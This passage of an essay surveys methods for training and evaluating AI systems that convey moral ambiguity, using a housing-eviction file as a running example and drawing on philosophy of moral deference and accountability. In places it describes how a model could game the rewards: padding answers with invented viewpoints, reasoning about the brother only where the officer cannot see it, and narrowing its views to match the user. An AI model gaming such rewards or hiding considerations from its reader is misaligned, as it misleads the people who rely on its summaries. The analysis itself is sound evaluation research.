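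reward = number of valid answers − (1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

Here cᵢ is 1 if answer i is on the list and 0 if it isn't. In one example, the patient was underweight, had a fever and was coughing up blood. The model's answers were tuberculosis, with a confidence of 0.40, and pneumonia and bronchitis, with 0.30 each.

The medical training data consisted of 25,000 patient descriptions, each with a list of plausible diagnoses. The other tasks were the general-knowledge questions with missing evidence and programming problems that have more than one solution. None of the tasks involved moral questions. The table compares the new method with ordinary RLCR, which gives one answer at a time and so had to answer each question several times.

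| Task | Measure | Ordinary RLCR | Several-answer RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | Correct answers per set | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| | Top answer correct | 55% | 43% |
| General knowledge | Correct answers per set | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| | Top answer correct | 17% | 19% |
| Programming | Correct answers per set | 0.89 | 1.38 |
| | Top answer correct | 27% | 48% |

Models trained to give several answers found more correct ones on every task, and Puri and colleagues report that the models' confidence in the full set was better calibrated. In medicine, however, their top answer was right less often, so a doctor who read only that answer would have been better off with the ordinary model. Asking for several answers without this training worked less well. When the researchers asked the ordinary RLCR model for three diagnoses in one response, it found only 0.49 correct ones on average, and its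 top answer was right 32% of the time.

Their treatment of confidence would be useful for moral ambiguity. The confidences add up to at most 1 when a question has only one right answer, but the total can exceed 1 when several answers can be right, because each has its own confidence. An officer could then distinguish a lack of information from a conflict of values. If the system can't tell whether the tenant's bank or the benefits office stopped the rent payments, it might give each explanation 0.5. If ending the tenancy and waiting are both defensible, it could give each 0.9.

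But someone would have to supply the list of defensible answers. For the diagnoses, that list came with the dataset. The model was also told to give exactly three diagnoses per patient. A housing system with the same rule would add two weak options to the file on the tenant who sublets at a profit, where ending the tenancy may be the only defensible choice. A model that reports confidence could rate the extra options close to zero, but without those figures they would look as defensible as the good one.

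### Rewarding coverage of viewpoints

Fu and colleagues reward viewpoint coverage, the share of reasonable positions on a question that an answer represents. This is also called Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of views a society finds acceptable at a given time. Their data came from ValuePrism, a set of 218,000 social situations (separate from the medical instrument of the same name). Each situation comes with perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. They removed near-duplicates and used language models to add perspectives until each situation had at least five.

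Their reward has three parts:

reward = α × coverage + β × uniqueness + format

Coverage is the share of the reference perspectives that the response matches, as judged by a program that compares meanings. Uniqueness is the number of distinct perspectives in the response divided by the total number it lists. The format term adds at most 0.2 for a consistent layout, and α and β weight coverage and uniqueness. Suppose the housing file has five reference perspectives. A response lists four perspectives, two of which make the same point about fairness to other tenants, and matches three of the references. Its coverage is 3/5 and its uniqueness is 3/4.

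Fu and colleagues scored the models' answers with a separate program that checks whether one text supports another. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, averaged 17 out of 100 before training and 47 afterwards. Asking the untrained model for several perspectives raised its score only to 27. The trained model, which has 3 billion parameters, also scored 37% higher on accuracy, in relative terms, than the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. Its score fell from 55 on situations with five perspectives to 42 on those with ten. The method also performed better with GPT-5.4 as the judge and on a separate benchmark.

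Fu and colleagues call the reference perspectives human, but a language model wrote them and people only reviewed them. A high score on this test may therefore partly show that one language model has learned to imitate another. If the references leave out people who depend on a tenant's care, the training would not reward mentioning the brother.

The reward also barely measures the text that a person would read. Each response contains a list of perspectives, followed by a prose summary. Coverage and uniqueness depend only on the list, and the summary can add at most 0.05 to the reward, for reusing the perspectives' names. A model could describe the carer's perspective fully in the list, then mention it only by name in the summary that the officer reads.

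Padding doesn't lower the reward either, because an extra viewpoint that matches none of the references leaves coverage unchanged and doesn't reduce uniqueness if it differs from the others. A model could therefore invent a moral defence of the profitable sublet without losing any reward. A developer could fix this by penalising viewpoints that match no reference, but that would also penalise a model for finding a good argument missing from the references.

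Coverage also gives every viewpoint equal importance. An officer might read one argument for ending the tenancy and one for waiting, and assume her colleagues were evenly split when nine in ten would wait. Distributional training conveys how many people hold each view but not their reasons, so a housing system might need both methods.

### Whose answers count

A developer who uses people's answers in place of an answer key has to choose whose answers to use. For example, 60% of officers might favour ending the tenancy, but only 30% of tenants and 10% of carers. A model could match any of these groups perfectly, so the landlord's choice of group would already be a value judgement about whose views matter. Developers face a similar objection when they write rules. The Lawfare critique calls Claude's constitution aggressively "WEIRD", which stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich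 and democratic.

Defenders of distributional training can reply that every alternative also depends on somebody's views, and that people can at least challenge the choice of a group that is named. If the system writes "Six in ten of our officers would end this tenancy", a tenants' association can ask what tenants would do, and the landlord can add that figure. This is a good reply as long as the officer sees which group was surveyed, since "60% support ending the tenancy" would hide the choice of group again. Adding more groups doesn't entirely remove the problem, because someone must still decide which ones to survey and how many figures an officer has time to read.

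A deeper objection is that popularity does not justify a moral view. In the 1950s many British landlords openly refused to let rooms to Black tenants. A model matched to those landlords' views would have accurately shown substantial support for the practice. Viewpoint coverage has a related weakness, because it depends on what a society currently finds acceptable. Fu and colleagues note that the Overton window shifts, so a model trained on today's window may leave out a view that most people will later hold.

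In principle, the system only needs to report popularity as a fact about people, since an officer can read that six in ten colleagues would end the tenancy and still agree with the other four. But she may treat the majority as a recommendation, especially if she has 39 other files to read. The training results above don't show how readers respond to such figures.

Another answer is to treat people's judgements as evidence, as in Robinson's epistemic solution. If most officers who know the facts and have thought about the case separately reach the same conclusion, that is some reason to think it is right. Their agreement is much weaker evidence if they all learned the policy at the same training day, since they may be repeating one person's reading of the hardship clause.

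Even independent judgements are a poor substitute for reasons. Suppose nine officers would end the tenancy, but the tenth remembers that the landlord once applied the hardship clause to a tenant's mother. A model that perfectly matched the distribution of their answers would give the tenth officer's answer a weight of 10% and leave out the precedent. A response that covered the tenth officer's reasoning would include the precedent, and the officer handling the file could look it up.

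## Measuring whether ambiguity was conveyed faithfully

A landlord who buys a model trained to show several viewpoints still has to check whether it does so on real files. Its output to the officer could omit a real conflict, as the five-line summary did, or include a false one, such as a claim that reasonable colleagues might keep a tenant who sublets the flat at a profit. Checking calibration would not reveal either error, because no later event will prove whether the brother's care outweighs fairness to other tenants.

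### Why a test needs clear cases

Suppose a panel of officers picks 50 contested files and 50 clear ones, and three systems summarise them all.

| System | Contested files flagged | Clear files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentions a conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Ends every summary with "This case raises complex ethical issues" | 50 | 50 |
| Describes the conflicts it finds | 40 | 5 |

The system with the stock sentence looks best when judged only on the contested files. The clear files show that its warning is useless, because the officer gets it whether or not her colleagues would disagree. Counting hedges has the same weakness, since a system can get a high count by adding "may" and "arguably" to every summary.

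Models seem to find too many viewpoints. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) tested leading models on a benchmark built from arguments and found that they overestimated how many distinct opinions a discussion contained and misread concessions. For example, "Although he owes five months' rent, he should stay" expresses one opinion, but a careless reader might count two. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which different groups of people agree, because a model that invents differences there is stereotyping. If officers and carers both think the profitable sublet should end, a model asked for the carers' view shouldn't make up an objection.

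### Asking people whether an answer represents them

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu et al., 2025) measures viewpoint coverage by asking the people who hold the viewpoints. Its test, OvertonBench, has 60 questions on politics, work, religion, family and other subjects where values differ. The researchers recruited a sample of 1,208 Americans that matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party, and gave each person three questions.

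For each question, participants wrote their own view and voted on at least ten views that others wrote. They also read eight models' answers and rated each from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully) on "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?"

A clustering program then used the votes to group people who agreed and disagreed with the same statements, and chose the number of groups that best separated them. The researchers therefore didn't have to list the viewpoints in advance. A group's viewpoint counts as covered if its members give the answer an average rating of at least 4. The score for one question is

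coverage = number of groups covered / number of groups

and a model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over all the questions. A weighted version adds up the shares of people in the covered groups instead, so that missing a rare view costs less than missing a common one.

In an invented example, five groups each hold a view on the housing file, and there are three possible answers. The first argues for ending the tenancy, the second gives the main argument on each side, and the third gives each of the five views one sentence.

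| Viewpoint | Share of people | One-sided answer | Two-sided answer | Five short sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the tenancy, as for anyone else in arrears | 40% | 4.8 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Wait, because of the brother | 25% | 1.6 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Agree a repayment plan | 20% | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| Find out why the rent stopped | 10% | 1.9 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Never evict a carer | 5% | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
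| **Coverage** | | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 |
| **Weighted coverage** | | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0 |

The two-sided answer rightly scores highest. But the answer with five short sentences scores zero, even though every group finds its view fairly well represented. The one-sided answer gets credit for satisfying one group. These scores depend heavily on the cut-off. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which adapts the measure to compromise statements for factions of simulated lawmakers, sets it at 3.75. With that cut-off, the five sentences would score 0.60, higher than both other answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report that changing the cut-off left their ranking of models stable, but the ranking might be less stable for a landlord comparing very different styles of summary.

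The eight models' scores, adjusted for question difficulty, ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Counting a view as covered if any of the models covered it would raise the score to 0.69. These models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. Fu and colleagues later tested GPT-5.4 on a modified version of the test, with an AI judge instead of human raters, and it scored 0.44 when asked for several perspectives.

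On the weighted version, an answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.524, higher than seven of the eight models. A developer who trained a model on that score could therefore raise it by making the model more one-sided. The unweighted version has less of this problem, because satisfying only one group per question would score just 0.169, and every model beat that. It also suits the housing file better, because tenants' carers may be few in any sample.

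The groups are small, however. About 60 people answered each question and formed seven to ten groups on average, so a typical group had six to nine members. Some had about three, so one person changing a rating from 5 to 2 would lower the group's average by a full point. Results also varied by subject. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score on the 15 political questions and one of the lowest on the other 45, while DeepSeek V3 did the reverse. A landlord should therefore test models on housing files instead of relying on a general ranking.

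### Coverage and validity

Coverage alone doesn't discourage padding with views that nobody holds, so Wu and Bodhwani pair it with validity:

validity = supported viewpoints in the answer / all viewpoints in the answer

A viewpoint is "supported" if people in the chosen group actually hold it or consider it defensible. Suppose "end the tenancy" is the only supported view of the profitable sublet, and a system gives that view plus three defences of the tenant. Its coverage is 1, but its validity is only 1/4, and low validity is a sign that the system has invented a conflict. For the original housing file, an answer that gives only two of the five supported views has a validity of 1 but a coverage of 2/5. Low coverage is a sign that the answer hides a conflict. Paraphrases must count as one view, or a system could improve its validity by rewording a supported view.

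Training that rewards coverage without penalising repetition can make responses longer without improving them. When Fu and colleagues removed the reward for distinct viewpoints, the model's responses kept getting longer after about 20 training steps, but it scored 53.9 on situations with five perspectives, compared with 54.6 for the version that kept the reward.

It may be better to compare a system's validity with that of a second group of officers than with a perfect score, since even people sometimes give a view that nobody else in a sample shares. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) compared answers from people and models, though on creative tasks, such as thinking of unusual uses for a rope, rather than moral questions. On the unusual-uses task, 90% of the answers from a second sample of people fell within the range of the first sample's answers, and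 they closely matched 89% of those answers. Models at a low temperature stayed within the range 97% of the time but matched only 21% of the first sample's answers. A higher temperature raised the share matched to 50% but lowered the share within the range to 92%.

The range of views a model covers can also depend on what the officer reveals about their own. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks real people's responses into separate claims and checks how many of those claims a model's answer includes. Models covered a narrower range of views when they had information about the user's beliefs. The landlord could test for this by running each file twice, once with a neutral request and once with "I think this one has to go."

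### Approval from both sides

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) object that OvertonBench ignores trade-offs. They argue that its score always improves as an answer adds perspectives, even though including one group's view can lower another group's approval, and longer answers are harder to read. OvertonBench may still detect some of the lost approval, because a group whose average rating falls from 4.1 to 3.9 no longer counts as covered.

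Stray and colleagues define a neutral answer by "maximum equal approval". They start with the answers that cannot be improved for one side without making them worse for the other, and choose the one on which the two sides' approval is closest. To test this, they asked 7,434 Americans where they stood on controversial issues and what they thought of AI answers on those issues. The study covered 20 issues and 1,600 answers. Some were the models' ordinary answers. GPT 5.4 also wrote answers for each side and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph. The table gives average approval of GPT 5.4's answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

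| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative side only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal side only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |

The balanced answer came closest to the definition on 60% of the issues, and each side liked it only a little less than an answer that took its own side. The drop in approval was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where conservatives' approval fell by 26%. The researchers attribute this to dislike of including the other side at all. "There are not two sides of this coin", one participant wrote about school vouchers.

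This is some evidence that people will accept balanced answers, but approval is a poor measure of whether an answer conveyed a conflict. Participants rated an answer that gave only their own side about as fair as the balanced one. An officer who already favours eviction might likewise consider "proceed" fair. The ratings of approval, bias, fairness and whether an answer included the participant's view were also strongly correlated, so participants seem to have made much the same judgement each time. OvertonBench's ratings of representation may also partly measure how much people like an answer.

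### Checklists written by experts

*MoReBench* (2025) scores moral reasoning against checklists, so the result doesn't depend on whether readers like the conclusion. It has 1,000 dilemmas, with 23 criteria each on average. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy took part in writing them, and another expert reviewed each checklist. Each criterion has a weight from −3 for something critically harmful to +3 for something critically important. A checklist for the housing file might include these:

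| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Mentions that the disabled brother would lose his home | +3 |
| Notes that the policy does not define "exceptional hardship" | +2 |
| Asks why the rent stopped | +1 |
| Treats the neighbour's complaint as proven | −3 |

An answer scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it meets every negative criterion and no positive one. An answer that mentions the brother, misses the next two criteria and doesn't treat the complaint as proven gets 6 of the 9 points, for a score of 67. Unlike MORPH-1K, which tests only consistency, a checklist can test whether an answer mentions a specific consideration, such as the brother.

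The checklists don't appear to favour one decision. For 30 of the dilemmas, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions, and the two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, which was not a significant difference. A landlord could therefore use such a checklist without first deciding whether the tenancy should end. But the experts' arguments scored well below the maximum, so a low score doesn't prove that a model reasons badly. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) examines this doubt by rescoring the original answers with revised checklists and with checklists written by models.

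*MoReBench* is better at detecting hidden conflicts than invented ones, because every scenario is a dilemma and fewer than one criterion in ten has a negative weight. Its main results also score the models' "thinking traces", the reasoning a model produces before its answer, or a summary of it. The officer may never see this text, so a model could get credit for considering the brother without telling her about him.

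Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so *MoReBench* also reports a score corrected for length:

corrected score = average score × 1,000 / average length in characters

A model that averages 60 with 2,000-character summaries gets 30, while one that averages 40 with 1,000-character summaries gets 40. The correction discourages padding, but a model that averages only 20 with 250-character summaries would get 80, so a landlord who wanted short summaries could end up rewarding the ones that leave out the most.

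### Finding planted ambiguities

A more direct test is to put known ambiguities into a case and see whether a model finds them. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* did this in 30 business scenarios, using four types of ambiguity: missing context, undefined terms, contradictory information and unclear wording. Each scenario contained three of the four types, and models had to name exactly three, so they could not simply list all four.

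| Model | Share of named types that were correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.956 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.922 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.878 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 Chat | 0.833 |

These scores are less impressive than they look, because a model that picked three types at random would average 0.75. Only one type was absent from each scenario, so the task was effectively to identify the missing one. A model could make at most one mistake per scenario, so the scores imply that Gemini got 26 of the 30 scenarios entirely right and DeepSeek got 15. Guessing would get seven or eight.

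The models were best at finding contradictions and undefined terms, which is encouraging for the hardship clause, and worst at spotting wording with two possible meanings. But the test cannot show whether they report ambiguity that isn't there, because every scenario contained three ambiguities. A fairer test would include scenarios with one ambiguity or none, and let the models answer "none".

### Testing how far a recommendation holds

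Some systems return only a recommendation, which leaves no viewpoints to count. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, judge a recommendation by how much the question can change before the answer does. They run four kinds of test, which for the housing file might look like this:

| Test | Example | Result if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Submit the same file ten times | No warrant |
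| Change only the presentation | List "wait" before "proceed" | No warrant |
| Make the case more specific | Add that the benefits office stopped a payment by mistake | Conditional warrant |
| Move to a broader or related case | Ask about a private landlord | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that survives all four has strong warrant. "Conditional warrant" would be particularly useful to the officer, because she would then know that the answer depends on a fact she could look up.

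Some evidence suggests that these categories track agreement among people. Across 100 choices between two options, people tended to agree more with one another when the recommendation had stronger warrant. This held for all seven models and was statistically significant for six. The categories also contained information that the models' stated confidence did not.

A model that always puts equal treatment first could still pass every test on a contested file, because it will answer "proceed" however the landlord words the question and whatever the benefits office did. The models in the VALUEPRISM study were often this consistent on cases that divided physicians. Strong warrant is therefore a reason to trust that the recommendation isn't just a result of how the question was worded, but the landlord would still need to ask people whether they agree with it.

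### Whether an AI judge can do the scoring

Most of these tests need somebody to read thousands of answers, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. On *MoReBench*, two human experts agreed well about whether answers met the criteria (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The AI judge scored 76 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines false passes and missed ones, for the category of answers it judged least accurately. Using GPT-5 as the judge raised the score to 77 but cost $156 instead of $2. This accuracy is good enough for comparing averages over many files, but less reassuring for checking whether a single summary mentioned one brother.

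Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict how individual participants would rate each answer, given the participant's written view and their ratings of other answers to the same question. Its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the participant's other ratings.

They also report a rank correlation of 0.88 between OvertonScores based on human ratings and those based on the judge. But they replaced the human ratings with the judge's for only one model at a time and kept the human ratings of the other seven, which makes a high correlation easier to get. If we compare the judge's eight scores directly with the eight human scores, the rank correlation is only about 0.26. Several models had similar scores, so small errors could change their order, but the judge also made one large error, placing Claude 3.7 Sonnet first when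 the human scores placed it seventh.

Judges may also struggle with answers that give several views. OvertonBench's judge rates how well a whole answer represents one user, so Fu and colleagues changed its instructions for such answers. They also tested whether language models could match an answer's viewpoints to a reference list. A judge has to notice invented conflicts when an answer has at least as many viewpoints as the list. In those cases, the best of four small models matched all the viewpoints correctly only 60% of the time, compared with 87% for a program trained to compare meanings.

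Wu and Bodhwani advise checking AI judges against people, particularly on perspectives where the judge's knowledge may be limited. A judge that overlooks carers would give full marks to a summary that also overlooks them, and this is more likely if the same model writes the summary and judges it. The landlord could ask some carers to score a sample of summaries and check where their scores differ from the judge's.

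### Testing the reader instead of the text

All these methods examine the output, but what matters in the end is the decision. A landlord could measure the effect on decisions by giving 100 officers the full file and another 100 the AI system's summary, chosen at random, and asking each whether to end the tenancy. Suppose 55% would end it after reading the file and 80% after reading the summary. The summary then moved the group by

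80 − 55 = 25 percentage points

As in the Anthropic trial, nobody has to decide which officers were right.

The readers should have different values, because an average can hide what happened to them. The landlord could measure values beforehand with a short questionnaire. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* used one with 21 descriptions of people, and participants rated how similar each person was to themselves. Suppose half of the officers care most about equal treatment and half about protecting vulnerable people:

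| Officers who put first | Would end it after the file | Would end it after the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 80% | 85% |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 30% | 75% |
| All officers | 55% | 80% |

The summary hardly affected officers who cared most about equal treatment, but it changed the decisions of many of the others, who would have objected if they had known about the brother. The disagreement between the two groups shrank from 50 points to ten.

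The same test can detect a conflict that the summary introduced. If 98% of officers would end the profitable sublet after reading the file, but only 70% would after reading a summary with arguments for both sides, the summary made a clear case look contested.

Scores based on the text would miss some of these effects. Two summaries with the same sentences in a different order get the same coverage score, even if one leads to more evictions. A summary that mentions the brother in its ninth paragraph would also get full marks on a checklist, even if no officer reads that far.

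The full file is an imperfect standard, though, because officers who skim 30 pages may miss the brother themselves. A good summary would then change their decisions for the better. The landlord would need to give them enough time and check afterwards what they remembered. A shift of zero doesn't prove that a summary was faithful either, since officers might make the same decision for worse reasons. Asking each officer for the best argument against their decision would help detect this.

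The main drawback of the reader test is the time it takes. If the file takes half an hour to read, 100 officers need 50 hours for one case. Even then, a measured shift of 25 points could plausibly reflect a true shift of anywhere from about 12 to 38 points, and reliably detecting a shift of ten points would take nearly 400 people in each group. Few landlords have that many officers, so most would have to share the work or recruit other readers. An AI system could read both versions hundreds of times for very little money, but if it gives the same answer nearly every time, it can't substitute for officers who disagree. Landlords could save staff time by scoring the text of every summary automatically and running the reader test only when the vendor changes the model, on a few contested and clear files.

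## Who should settle the moral question

After a landlord has measured how much of a conflict its summaries hide, it still has to decide how much they should show. Philosophers have long debated a similar question about whether people should take one another's moral advice on trust. The two sides of that debate disagree less about contested cases than they seem to.

### Taking a moral answer on trust

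Suppose the system recommends waiting, waiting is right, and the officer waits only because the system told her to. The brother keeps his home, but many philosophers would still find something odd about how she decided. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) points out that nobody minds if you take a friend's word that animals can suffer. Taking the friend's word that eating them is wrong, without hearing why, seems different. Hills calls such a verdict "pure moral testimony", and a recommendation to wait, given without reasons, would be an example.

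On Hills's account, the officer lacks moral understanding, which is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why waiting is right can follow another person's explanation, repeat it in her own words and reason from the brother's needs to the conclusion. She can do the same in similar cases, such as that of a tenant who looks after a frail neighbour. An officer who has only the verdict has no reasoning to apply to the tenant's case. Hills adds that the officer's action, though right, lacks moral worth because she did not do it for the reasons that make it right. The same is true of a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because someone said to.

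Deferring to someone else on a moral question seems suspicious. Sarah McGrath showed in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) why this is puzzling for moral realists, who believe that there are objective moral facts. People readily defer to experts about obscure scientific facts, so if some people know the moral facts better than others, deferring to them should seem just as normal. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that it seems suspicious because we are usually deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than we are.

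*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that there is nothing wrong with moral deference as such. A couple planning a wedding may ask a friend whether it is fair to request more money from the richer parents, because the friend, unlike them, has no stake in the answer. Some people are also better at noticing unfairness, just as some doctors are better at reading X-rays, and a trainee may improve by asking an experienced colleague. Sliwa attributes the oddity of philosophers' examples to features other than the deference itself. For instance, someone who phones a friend to ask whether to save a drowning child is alarming because he doesn't already know the answer.

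According to Hills, Sliwa limits this defence by accepting that it is a mistake to trust someone's word on a controversial moral question, because nobody can expect to find a reliable source on it. The same would hold for controversial questions outside morality. Hills accepts that people whose judgement is badly biased may do better to follow someone else's. So neither gives the officer much reason to trust a bare "proceed" when reasonable colleagues would disagree.

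In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch gives a stronger argument for deferring. He holds that people must minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and that this sometimes requires them to defer to a moral expert. If an officer would wrong the tenant in 30 of every 100 hard cases and her adviser would do so in only ten, she would wrong 20 more tenants by judging for herself, and her moral understanding would do little to compensate them.

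But the officer needs some reason to believe those numbers. In Enoch's main example (2014), the narrator tends to support his country's wars when they start and regret it weeks later. His colleague Alon criticises each war from the first day, and the narrator always ends up agreeing with him. When another war begins and the narrator has to vote on funding it, he should follow Alon, even though this war seems justified to him. He can check Alon's record by comparing what Alon said about earlier wars with what he himself thought once he had calmed down.

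A landlord could build a similar record by having officers decide old files again, with plenty of time and without seeing the system's recommendations, and then comparing their decisions with those recommendations. Officers who saw the recommendations might repeat them, as analysts in the Anthropic trial repeated the agent's arguments as their own, and that kind of agreement is no evidence that the system was right. No current system appears to have such a record on contested cases. Until one does, Enoch's argument shows only that deferring could be right.

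Even if an AI system has a good record, its reasons are still useful. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that even when an AI system outperforms experts, people should weigh its answer with the rest of their evidence instead of letting it replace that evidence. An officer who has seen only "proceed" has no other evidence to weigh. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) describes the worry that people who leave moral judgements to AI will lose the ability to make them. They would then also be unable to tell whether the AI was still reliable.

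### Choices without a best answer

Enoch's argument assumes that one of the options is wrong. In *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter in the collection *AI Morality*, Chang says this isn't true of some choices, because the options are "on a par". Two options are on a par if we can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically each is better in some respects, as with a career in medicine and one in architecture. Chang calls choices between such options hard choices.

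Two options are not necessarily equal just because neither is better. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, illustrates this with a choice between working as a musician and working as an accountant. If the two jobs were exactly equal, raising the accountant's salary by $500 a year would make accounting the better choice, yet most people who were torn before would still be torn. In the housing case, if the tenant found £50 towards the arrears, waiting would become a slightly better option, but an officer who could not decide before would probably still be undecided.

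Chang thinks nothing about the options themselves rules out flipping a coin when people are merely uncertain which is better, but that it is never permissible to flip one on the grounds that the options are on a par. Kozlovski explains that the person must instead commit to one option, which creates a new reason for choosing it. Someone who commits to artistic pleasure over financial security has a reason to become a musician that the facts alone did not supply. On this view, people look for an existing answer in ordinary decisions but create one in hard choices.

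Chang expects machines to go on making decisions for people, and she does not conclude that they should only assist. She wants them designed to recognise hard choices so that a human can step in. This supports showing decision makers the moral ambiguity in those cases and leaves the system free to settle the rest.

A sceptic can reply that the £50 test shows only that the officer's estimate is rough. Someone who lifts two suitcases and judges them about equally heavy won't change her mind when you put a sock in one, though one may well have been heavier all along. Perhaps either ending the tenancy or waiting is better, and the officer can't tell which. In that case Enoch's duty applies again, since a better judge might be able to tell. This is hard to rule out by watching how people choose.

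The idea of commitment also fits the musician's decision better than the housing officer's, because the musician will live with the insecure income, while the brother, not the officer, would live with the eviction. He should not lose his home so that she can determine her own values. Kozlovski's examples include commitments by companies and societies, and a commitment of that kind suits the housing case. The landlord could publicly commit to reading "exceptional hardship" as including hardship to people who live with the tenant. The system would then need to show the unclear clause to the head of housing only once, and officers could apply the answer to every later file.

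### Who answers for the eviction

A public landlord is accountable for its evictions. The tenant can appeal against the officer's decision, and voters can remove the politicians who wrote the policy. Neither tenants nor voters can hold the company that trained the model accountable in these ways. If the model's weighting of the moral considerations decides the case, the people accountable for the eviction have not really made the decision.

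Susienka goes further in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, arguing that someone facing a life-altering decision is owed a person who appreciates what it means for their life, makes the decision and communicates it, even if an AI system would always reach the same conclusions as human experts. Susienka argues that leaving the decision to a machine degrades the dignity of both the person affected and the official who gave up the responsibility. The paper is about judges and doctors, but a housing officer's relationship to a tenant seems similar enough for the argument to apply. An officer who has never heard of the brother cannot appreciate what her decision means for him, so her signature alone would not meet Susienka's demand.

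Many tenants might prefer a correct decision from a machine to a heartfelt mistake by an officer. Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls this kind of reply a "Better Decision Argument": people have a right to the better decision, whoever or whatever makes it. Cox objects that it assumes the designers know what "better" is. A machine might correctly predict every consequence of an eviction and still leave everyone just as unsure whether to go ahead.

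Cox also weakens a popular argument on the other side, that humans should decide because they can explain themselves. A judge who responds rationally to uncertainty about what she ought to do will often write an opinion that does not fully match her reasoning. An officer might likewise wait because that seemed the safer mistake, then write "exceptional hardship" on the form. If the system has shown the officer the conflict, there is at least a record of it, even if the officer's real reasons go unrecorded.

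The demand for a responsible human can also produce a scapegoat. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes people who take the blame when automated systems fail, even though they had little control over them. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples to protect the driver, but here the nearest operator takes the damage and protects the technology. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off the backup pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, a newspaper blamed it primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

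An officer with a five-line summary is in a similar position, because her screen leaves out information in the file that she needs. Showing her the conflict would help if she has the time and authority to act on it, but otherwise it could make her position worse. If the vendor puts a warning on every file and the landlord allows two minutes for each, the warnings mostly protect the vendor and the landlord, because when the brother ends up in a hostel, both can say she was warned.

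### When the system should settle it

Some questions should not get a balanced answer. Suppose the neighbour's letter adds that "people like that" should not be living in the building. If the system listed this as a consideration in favour of eviction, it would wrongly treat prejudice as a legitimate reason. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* proposes a moral threshold, which excludes impermissible arguments before the system weighs the others. Robinson similarly treats the search for agreement as a first step, after which another method has to deal with any remaining disagreement. The system should still mention the remark, because it is evidence about whether to believe the noise complaint.

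The danger is that whoever sets the threshold may set it in the wrong place, as the landlords who refused Black tenants in the 1950s would have done. A threshold is safer if it is based on something that officers and tenants can look up and challenge, such as equality law, than if it exists only in a model's training.

Emergencies also call for a settled answer. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* describes a hypothetical care robot whose patient has severe cognitive impairment and is resisting essential treatment in a way that endangers him and others. A list of arguments about autonomy and harm would be useless at that moment. The paper proposes to have a slow system reason through such conflicts in advance and train a faster one to respond. A landlord can similarly make a rule that staff enter a flat at once if someone smells gas, and debate privacy when writing the rule. An eviction is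 not this kind of emergency, even when staff have a long queue of files.

Biased officers are a harder case. Hills recounts Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it, and so should believe the women who point it out to him. An officer whom the tenant shouted at last week may need similar help. But the adviser must be free of her bias without adding a worse one. Susienka discusses COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, which wrongly marked Black people as high risk more often than white people. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) reports a warning by Klincewicz and Frank that an AI system designed to detect moral facts may misclassify bias as moral fact. An officer who followed such a system would replace a grudge against one tenant with an error that affects thousands. Passing the file to a colleague who has never met the tenant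 would deal with the grudge more simply.

Equal treatment seems to give the best case for resolving. If the landlord picks one rule and the system applies it, tenants in the same position get the same answer. Cox argues that simply picking is a mistake when nobody is sure which rule is right, because it ignores what is at stake if the choice is wrong. Suppose the landlord thinks there is a 60% chance that equal treatment should come first, which would make waiting a minor wrong with a score of 1. There is a 40% chance that the brother's care should come first, which would make eviction a grave wrong with a score of 10. Then

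expected wrong of ending the tenancy = 0.4 × 10 = 4

expected wrong of waiting = 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

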